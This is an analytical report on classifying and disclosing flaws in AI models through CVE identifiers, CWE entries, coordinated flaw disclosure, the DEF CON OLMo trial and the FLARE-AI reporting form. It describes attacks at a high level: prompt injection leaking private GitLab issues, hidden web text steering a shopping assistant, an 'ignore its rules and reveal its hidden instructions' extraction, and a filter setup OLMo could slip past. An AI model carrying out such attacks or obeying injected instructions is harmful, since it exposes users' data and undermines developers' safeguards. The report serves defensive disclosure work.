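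Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt with a printed pattern, designed by other researchers, that hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two well-known programs for detecting people in images. Their imaginary entry, "CVE-tee", could include more useful advice than an entry for gradient descent because it described a particular model and a particular attack. A site that used one of these detectors could require visitors to wear a uniform, or it could install infrared cameras, which would force an attacker to create a heat pattern.

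But the affected product was hard to identify. Faster R-CNN's developers had released it in one programming language and then another, and other people had rebuilt it for several more libraries. Each version could have its own trained copies. A CNA would have to decide which of these were similar enough to share an identifier and then find them all.

At the time, every trained model was also vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would have been released with an open CVE entry. Spring and colleagues thought this might warn people to take care but might discourage researchers from sharing models. They expected no more than several hundred new identifiers a year. That estimate looks far too low now that Hugging Face hosts millions of models, unless CNAs ignored nearly all of them.

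### What the current rules say

The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Unlike the 2020 rules, they include a strict definition of a vulnerability. The first half of the definition describes a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half repeats CERT/CC's definition, which requires only that someone can violate a security policy. A semicolon joins the halves, and the rules don't specify how to treat a case that meets only the second. A jailbreak that gives someone real help with a weapon could be such a case.

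CNAs "should" accept an owner's view that its product has a vulnerability but no longer have to, so vendors have slightly less power than before. CNAs should also reject issues that have no security impact. Examples of such impact include giving an attacker more access and making a service less available, but the list ends with "another violation of security policy", so it doesn't settle what counts as a security impact.

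Another rule allows, but does not require, CNAs to decide that a change in society has created a vulnerability. MD5 became insecure as computers got faster, and people came to regard sending unencrypted data as unacceptable. The public's rising expectations of chatbots, which Piao and colleagues describe, are a similar change. A CNA could therefore argue that a chatbot's readiness to help with a weapon has become a vulnerability.

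The current rules generally allow identifiers for flaws in hosted services. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. It should assign an identifier if a flaw could do significant harm or if people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must include a tag indicating this. EchoLeak, a prompt injection in the hosted assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, has the identifier CVE-2025-32711, although customers couldn't install a patch themselves.

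Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a CNA must not assign an identifier to a vulnerability that will stay private. A jailbreak covered by a permanent confidentiality agreement therefore can't have one. Version 4.2.0 also requires every CNA to offer a way to request identifiers without terms that prevent publication. If a CNA doesn't, it loses its right to decide first, and the researcher can ask another CNA. So a developer that became a CNA couldn't make a confidential bounty the only way to request an identifier.

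### The AI Working Group's draft guidance

The CVE Program has an AI Working Group to clarify which AI issues should get identifiers. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that in early January 2025 the group was drafting a document to guide CNAs. Two weeks later it reported to the Board on a survey that asked its members which specific cases deserved an identifier. The results were "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still clarifying basic terms, including the difference between a model and a system.

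Keller writes in *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, that the group's early view was that ways around detection generally shouldn't get identifiers. Prompt injection could qualify if it had the effects of a traditional vulnerability, such as leaking data. This is close to the outcome view and to the line Google draws in its bounty.

By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection and faults in how programs load model files. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits. The rules approved in August 2026 mention AI only in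 the ban on deciding by type of technology, so CNAs still have to fit AI cases into rules written for software in general.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, takes a firmer position than the working group. It argues that AI models don't fit the purpose of CVE identifiers, because most attacks exploit the way models are expected to behave. It allows one possible exception for models that someone has deliberately backdoored, because people can track the altered weights as a distinct item. The CVE rules could allow this, since they let a CNA treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours bringing new standards for AI vulnerabilities into the CVE Program, so that AI security develops alongside the rest of cybersecurity.

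The rules on shared weaknesses give the working group's view some support. Each product that uses a component insecurely gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to use the component, in which case all the products share one. A company can build a reasonably safe email assistant on a model that follows hidden instructions, for instance by limiting what the assistant can send and to whom. On that reading, the identifier belongs to the application that lacks such limits. If no application could be made safe, the rules would require one identifier for the weakness itself. Nearly every product with a language model would then have the same permanent entry, and scanner reports of it would provide no new information.

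### A prompt injection that received an identifier

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems with it in posts called issues. Some issues are private because they describe unannounced products or unrepaired security faults. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists a flaw in GitLab's Enterprise Edition that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. A researcher with the username joaxcar reported the flaw through GitLab's bounty on HackerOne.

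The record looks much like Apache's. It lists three ranges of affected versions, starting with 16.0, and GitLab fixed the flaw in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator or a scanner can compare those numbers with the installed version. The description covers what the attacker gains but doesn't name the language model involved. The administrator doesn't need the name, because they can install the new version of GitLab but can't repair the model.

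Suppose a user, in their own session, got the same model to write something its developer forbids. The flaw wouldn't be in any version of GitLab, and installing a new one wouldn't fix it. The user would have gained no unauthorized access and GitLab's customers would have lost no data, so a CNA that followed the rule on security impact would probably refuse an identifier.

Similarly, under another rule, CNAs should not treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. That description seems to cover a filter that looks for dangerous requests. The rule makes exceptions if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. A crash that made the filter let every answer through could therefore qualify as a vulnerability, but a request worded to get past a working filter would not.

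The rules don't completely exclude an identifier for a jailbreak, however. A developer could declare that its refusals on biological weapons are part of its security policy and that a universal jailbreak violates it. Other CNAs should then agree. If a CNA can't decide after a serious effort, under the rules it should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. An outsider who wants an identifier against the developer's wishes has a harder task, and would have to go through a dispute process if the flaw is unpublished.

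Some direct prompt injections already have identifiers. CVE-2026-126767, published on 11 November 2026, concerns REMS, OpsTree's monitoring product. A logged-in user can tell its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The attack doesn't leak other customers' data, and it has a severity score of 4.3 out of 10 in the CVE record. Mozilla's 0din wouldn't pay for a similar finding in any of the models on its list. VulnCheck, a security company, assigned the identifier as the CNA; OpsTree did not. VulnCheck considered the confidentiality of the hidden instructions enough to treat their disclosure as a vulnerability.

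### CWE entries and the AI Vulnerability Database

The analysts who preferred CWE could cite an existing entry, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle inputs altered to fool them. Spring and colleagues also cited a list by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard of 11 ways people can deliberately make machine learning fail. CWE-1039 matched only one of these, so they thought CWE needed at least ten more entries.

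Two later entries concern generative AI. CWE-1426 is for products that don't properly check a model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy. Because it includes content policies, it could cover a supermarket's recipe assistant that lets a martini recipe through. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, is for prompt injection. It describes products that combine outside text with the developer's instructions in such a way that the model can't tell them apart.

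The entry says that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious, although the entry's title suggests that a careful programmer could neutralise the input, as programmers do to prevent SQL injection. It also says that jailbreaking, and indirect injection from sources the product should never have trusted, might need a different CWE entry. So even a catalogue of broad types has no obvious place for jailbreaks. In November 2026 one public database listed only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. That figure probably misses some prompt injections, since CNAs can file them under older types such as command injection.

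A CWE entry avoids the missing-owner problem, because nobody has to own a type of weakness. It also doesn't start a repair deadline. Programmers can learn from it what to avoid, but a hospital that bought a model last year won't find out from the entry that its model has the weakness.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue that gives its own identifiers to failures of particular AI systems. It covers ethical and performance problems as well as security, so it could list a hiring model that ranks applicants from one group lower, which the CVE Program would almost certainly refuse to do. This breadth makes AVID better suited to flaws in the broad sense, but an AVID identifier doesn't trigger the scans and repair deadlines that a CVE identifier does.

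### AI companies as finders of software flaws

Much of the CVE Program's work on AI in 2026 was about using AI to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software, rather than about flaws in AI models. Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, told a conference in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). She spoke a few days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had reportedly found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities.

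The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce. The company can't assign an identifier if the affected product's supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, it must contact the supplier first, and can publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

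According to one sentence in the document, the pilot will focus research on "frontier labs' products and applications" that are in wide use. That could mean the AI companies' own products, but the detailed requirements are about dealing with other suppliers. Either way, the pilot adds no rule on jailbreaks or harmful output. Participants must also identify the product by pointing to a repository or download, which would be awkward for a flaw in a hosted model.

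The CVE Program (2026) also held an online forum in July on vulnerabilities found with AI, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Participants mostly discussed the volume of reports. Some said they were receiving ten times as many as before, and described duplicates, false positives and exhausted staff. Flaws in AI products came up only in survey comments, where some people mentioned prompt attacks, data leaks and immature AI libraries.

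The pilot and the forum matter to flaws in models mainly because any new kind of report would compete for the same reviewers. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher, argued at the forum that a growing catalogue is no cause for panic, because the CVE Program exists to name vulnerabilities and only a few need urgent action. This is a fair answer to people worried about the catalogue's size, but it is less reassuring for CNAs, which have to check a flaw before they name it.

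### What a record of a model flaw would have to name

Suppose a CNA did decide to give an identifier to a universal jailbreak. The record would need details that GitLab's could leave out.

| Detail | GitLab's prompt injection | A jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Product | GitLab Enterprise Edition | The model and the service through which people use it |
| Version | Three ranges of version numbers | A dated label for the exact model, or the dates of testing |
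| Safeguards | Not needed | The filters, standing instructions and settings in use |
| Behaviour | Reveals the contents of a private issue | The kinds of forbidden request that the model answers, and in how much detail |
| Success rate | Not needed | The number of attempts and successes for each kind of request |

The current rules would allow most of this. A record can identify a product by dates as well as version numbers, which helps when a developer changes a hosted model without renaming it. The rules don't require a record to list safeguards or a success rate, but a CNA could put them in the written description. For the supermarket's assistant, a CNA might usefully record that the 3 March version, with that day's filter, gave out banned cocktail recipes in 18 of 60 attempts.

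An earlier project, Language Model Vulnerability and Exposure (LVE), tried to record flaws in language models this way. According to Starlog, a website about software, its entries include the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, and a program that checks whether the flaw is still there. This makes a flaw much easier to reproduce, but publishing the exact prompt for a weapons jailbreak would give it to attackers. CVE records must link to public information about the specific vulnerability, though they don't have to include a working attack. A CNA could publish the behaviour and the success rate and send the prompt only to people who need to test it, but everyone else would have to trust the reported rate.

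Deciding when two jailbreaks need separate identifiers would also be hard. Under the rules, a CNA that isn't sure it can separate the fixes should assign one identifier, and it may split the entry later. That is a sensible default for two wordings that work on one model, since retraining might stop both. But different products should get separate identifiers if they don't share vulnerable code, or if the CNA is unsure whether they do. A jailbreak that worked on models from six developers could therefore get six identifiers, none of which would show that the same prompt works on all of the models.

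The CNA would then have to update the record when important facts change, such as when a fix becomes available. But a success rate measured in March could be wrong by April if the developer had quietly adjusted its filters. Companies that build products on the model couldn't tell whether the record applied to them unless the developer told them which combination of model and filters they were using.

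## Reporting flaws that affect several developers

A single jailbreak can work on models from several developers, but the first developer to hear about it usually doesn't tell the others. Longpre and colleagues, who built the FLARE-AI reporting form, found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The finder therefore has to work out which companies are affected and report to each of them, or some may remain exposed.

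Software companies face a similar problem when their products share code, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact all of them. The coordinator can trace the affected products through the shared code, but to find out which models a jailbreak affects, somebody has to try it on each one. CERT/CC and the US agency CISA have begun to handle AI cases, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about such coordinators.

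Reporting a flaw to every affected company doesn't guarantee a fix. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and other researchers, who reported that various commercial language models were vulnerable to the same hidden alteration of a text. Boucher's group received little response, and most providers didn't fix the flaw at the time.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a process that keeps the basic sequence of coordinated disclosure for software. As an example, they cite researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT output its training data, told OpenAI, and published 90 days later.

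The main change is the test for a valid report. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's documented intent and scope, whereas FLARE-AI's definition refers to any explicit or implicit policy. Their process relies on model cards, in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. Each card would state the model's purpose, with measurable targets where possible. For a malware detector, the targets might be to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless files and miss no more than 10% of malicious ones. The card would also list known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within a year, and reports about those would be out of scope.

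This approach takes into account that models make mistakes. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter is much more valuable.

The finder submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the model card. The vendor checks the samples and decides whether they show a violation. It can reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the finder picked ten bad answers out of thousands. After accepting a report, the vendor keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, since a flaw can return when the model changes.

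Cattell and colleagues propose that a finder who disagrees with the vendor could appeal to a panel of independent experts. The CVE system and the large bounty platforms already have ways to settle disputes, but Cattell and colleagues want the panel to be able to overrule a vendor about its own model. The panel could examine the vendor's confidential data without publishing it. They suggest that the outside experts whom policymakers want to audit AI systems could also serve on the panel, but they don't settle who would appoint or pay the panel's members.

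They expect few appeals, because finders and vendors settle most CVE cases directly. That may be optimistic, since people disagree more about how a model should behave than about whether a server leaking memory is a flaw. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell acknowledges that the paper doesn't discuss the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody had tested it.

The process also does little for flaws that several developers share. The panel would judge each report against one model's card, so someone who found a universal jailbreak would have to argue a separate case for every model. They might win against Meta's Llama 2, which has a detailed card, and lose against an early Mistral model, whose sparse card describes it as a base for other people's systems. Companies that build on the Mistral model would still need to know about the jailbreak, even though the decisions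 may fairly reflect what each developer promised.

### The trial at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the process at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and prepared 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

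The organisers had deliberately written a model card whose claims OLMo couldn't meet. It claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of language models and that WildGuard, a separate filtering model, would prevent harmful ones. Participants had to show that a problem was important, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted the card. Software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

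Cattell and colleagues had planned for an independent panel to settle disputes, but the panel that ruled on the reports came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants discuss their reports with the panel, but the trial didn't test whether outsiders could overrule a vendor.

The panel sent most reports back at the first check, most often because a participant had shown one example of a known type of failure instead of a systematic problem. Many participants were used to software bounties, where one working demonstration can be enough. The panel responded by offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw.

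Participants then began mass-producing single jailbreaks for $50 each, so the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later restriction. After several discussions with the panel, he showed more general ways past the filter and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 awards. They recommend small rewards for single examples, with a limit on how many a programme will pay for.

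Through the reports, the panel also found a problem in how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it triggered a new prompt telling OLMo to refuse. It didn't block the answer, so OLMo could still fail to refuse. The panel hadn't expected this setting, and participants didn't know about it. They couldn't have learned from a model card for OLMo alone how well the whole system would resist a jailbreak.

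The panel needed more than knowledge of computing to judge the reports. It consulted legal experts and had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues advise vendors not to support a use unless they have someone qualified to judge reports about it.

### Repairing a flaw by promising less

One participant with a background in policy research showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card could be read as a promise that OLMo was suitable for this, so the panel changed the card to say that it wasn't, but this didn't change OLMo's behaviour.

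McGregor and colleagues say the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to give courts citations invented by a chatbot, as some lawyers have done. But a lawyer who uses OLMo through another company's app may never see the card.

This case illustrates an objection to defining a flaw as a departure from the documentation. A vendor can remove the flaw by promising less, and a vendor that promises very little from the start may never have a reportable flaw. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose would fall within the scope of the model's card, even if the vendor never intended it. If many people asked OLMo for legal advice, the developer couldn't avoid reports about bad advice simply by disclaiming that use.

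The proposal does not set the threshold, and often only the vendor of a hosted model knows how people use it. The panel could recommend temporary protections or decide that a flaw warrants public disclosure, but the panel's decisions would have little force unless the vendor joined the process.

McGregor and colleagues suggest that vendors could also list the uses for which they have evidence that a model is safe, and treat all others as unsupported. Vendors would still promise less, but customers would know what the vendor had tested. This would be a large change for developers, who usually present their models as suitable for almost anything.

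Defining a flaw by reference to a model's documentation works reasonably well for legal advice but badly for help with a weapon. A developer shouldn't be able to make such help acceptable by adding a line to its documentation. FLARE-AI's broader definition handles the weapon case better because it includes implicit policies.

### What 12 reporting systems ask for

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three allow anonymous reports. Eight coordinate with other organisations, and nine offer a way to make a report public.

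The amount of information they request varies greatly. The table shows six of the systems and FLARE-AI. Some numbers are ranges because certain questions appear only after particular answers.

| Reporting form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
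| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

A researcher who reported the same flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC would have to fill in at least 30 required fields, many of them for much the same information, and might still leave out something important. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the researcher accessed it and where she was, but most forms ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether she has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

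### One report for many recipients

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and bounty platforms. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to investigate. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only six fields and shows optional ones when earlier answers make them relevant.

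Security researchers tried prototypes of the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Comments from the experts led to several changes, such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. The form now also asks about harm to individuals and harm to society separately, because a flaw such as a chatbot's flattery might seem minor in one conversation but do serious damage across a population.

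FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, whether real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine the type of report and the questions that follow. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can make a supermarket's AI assistant order lemons, but no customer has received any yet. She would answer no, yes and no, and the form would ask her more about possible attackers.

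FLARE-AI then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other software can interpret it. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI can suggest the model's developer as a recipient, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. The finder chooses who receives the report, and FLARE-AI sends it by email or directly to the recipients' software. She can also download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, because it would be an attractive target for attackers.

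*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a complementary arrangement in which recipients subscribe to labels on flaw reports. Meta could receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3", for example, while a government agency could follow reports about cybersecurity. A company that had built a product on Llama could presumably subscribe too. This would help with flaws in widely used models, because the person who finds a flaw can't know every company that depends on the model.

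Longpre and colleagues haven't shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination, and they leave those questions to future research. They also give no figures on repairs. Their evidence so far is mainly comments from people who tried or reviewed prototypes. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports, but a company can ignore a report it receives, much as most providers did with Boucher's.

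Making reports easier to distribute could also make triage harder. If someone sends a worthless report to 20 organisations, a team at each may have to read it. Security researchers warned during the consultation that slightly reworded versions of the same report could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. The paper's summary of major design changes doesn't include this feature.

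### When to publish a flaw that nobody can fix

A 90-day disclosure deadline puts pressure on a vendor, but if a model flaw has no fix, every user may still be exposed when the deadline passes. Publishing the method would then mainly help attackers.

AI researchers have no settled rule for reporting flaws that affect several developers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes disagreement over whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release prompts at all. Some researchers share findings only with close contacts, so other people learn about serious flaws late or can't check the results. McGregor and colleagues also leave open what a vendor should disclose and when.

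Secrecy is easiest to justify when outsiders can't protect themselves, as with a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a weapon. But the developers of other models need the prompt to check their own safeguards. Keeping it from them leaves their models exposed if someone else finds the same method, just as two researchers independently found the flaw in Keras.

Early publication is more useful when customers can limit the damage. For example, a company that learns its email assistant obeys hidden instructions can restrict what the assistant sends, even without knowing the exact wording of the attack.

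A reasonable compromise is to publish a warning without the method, as a CVE record for a jailbreak could. The finder would send the full details privately to every affected developer, and a coordinator would list the affected products and likely effects publicly on a fixed date. The method would stay private for longer, with regular reviews of whether it still works. FLARE-AI is similarly designed to give developers the full technical details but send incident databases only public information.

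Private reporting becomes riskier as more people receive the details. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 26% with 30. A finder should therefore send a dangerous prompt only to organisations that can test or repair an affected system, and send the others a description without the prompt.

Waiting to publish a warning until every downloaded copy of an open-weight model is safe would mean never publishing it. A fixed date for the warning would at least let companies that use those copies add their own filters or switch to another model.

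### Legal protection for testers

To check whether a jailbreak works on several companies' hosted models, a researcher usually needs an account with each company. In a 2024 paper, Longpre, Kapoor and their colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can end a project even without legal action, and the paper warns that the risk of suspension gives researchers a reason to study milder flaws.

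Under the safe harbor proposal, companies would promise legal protection to good-faith researchers who follow their disclosure policies, and would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise is hard to keep because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or non-profits could authorise researchers' accounts, or that companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

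Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not cover someone who tests a hiring model for bias or a chatbot for dangerous medical advice. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) likewise argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. The department's policy also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing.

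On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard way for companies to authorise and legally protect testing of their AI systems. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to extend protection to research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. HackerOne's existing safe harbor for security research excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they start.

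The new framework fills a gap in the Justice Department's policy, but it relies on companies to adopt it, so someone who wanted to try one jailbreak on six developers' models would need protection from all six. A developer also can't give a researcher permission to possess child sexual abuse material, even as evidence that its image generator is unsafe.

### Legal duties to report AI flaws

Incident-reporting laws mostly cover events that have already happened. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A duty limited to incidents wouldn't require a developer to tell the authorities about a jailbreak that a researcher had found privately but nobody had used.

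Laws on vulnerability disclosure can apply before any harm occurs. Cattell and colleagues note that US civilian agencies must have vulnerability disclosure policies, that the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up coordinated disclosure, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the same of software manufacturers. These rules help a finder because an organisation with a disclosure process must have some way to receive her report.

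However, as Cattell and colleagues describe these laws, none of them requires a company that learns of a jailbreak to warn other developers, even if the company must have a process for receiving reports. The laws also concern vulnerabilities, so a company that regards jailbreaks as content problems could argue that they don't apply. That argument would be much weaker for a prompt injection that leaks customers' email.

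A company with a legal duty to report still has to do so itself, even though some of the organisations that receive FLARE-AI's reports can forward them to the authorities. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to help organisations coordinate, and it doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.
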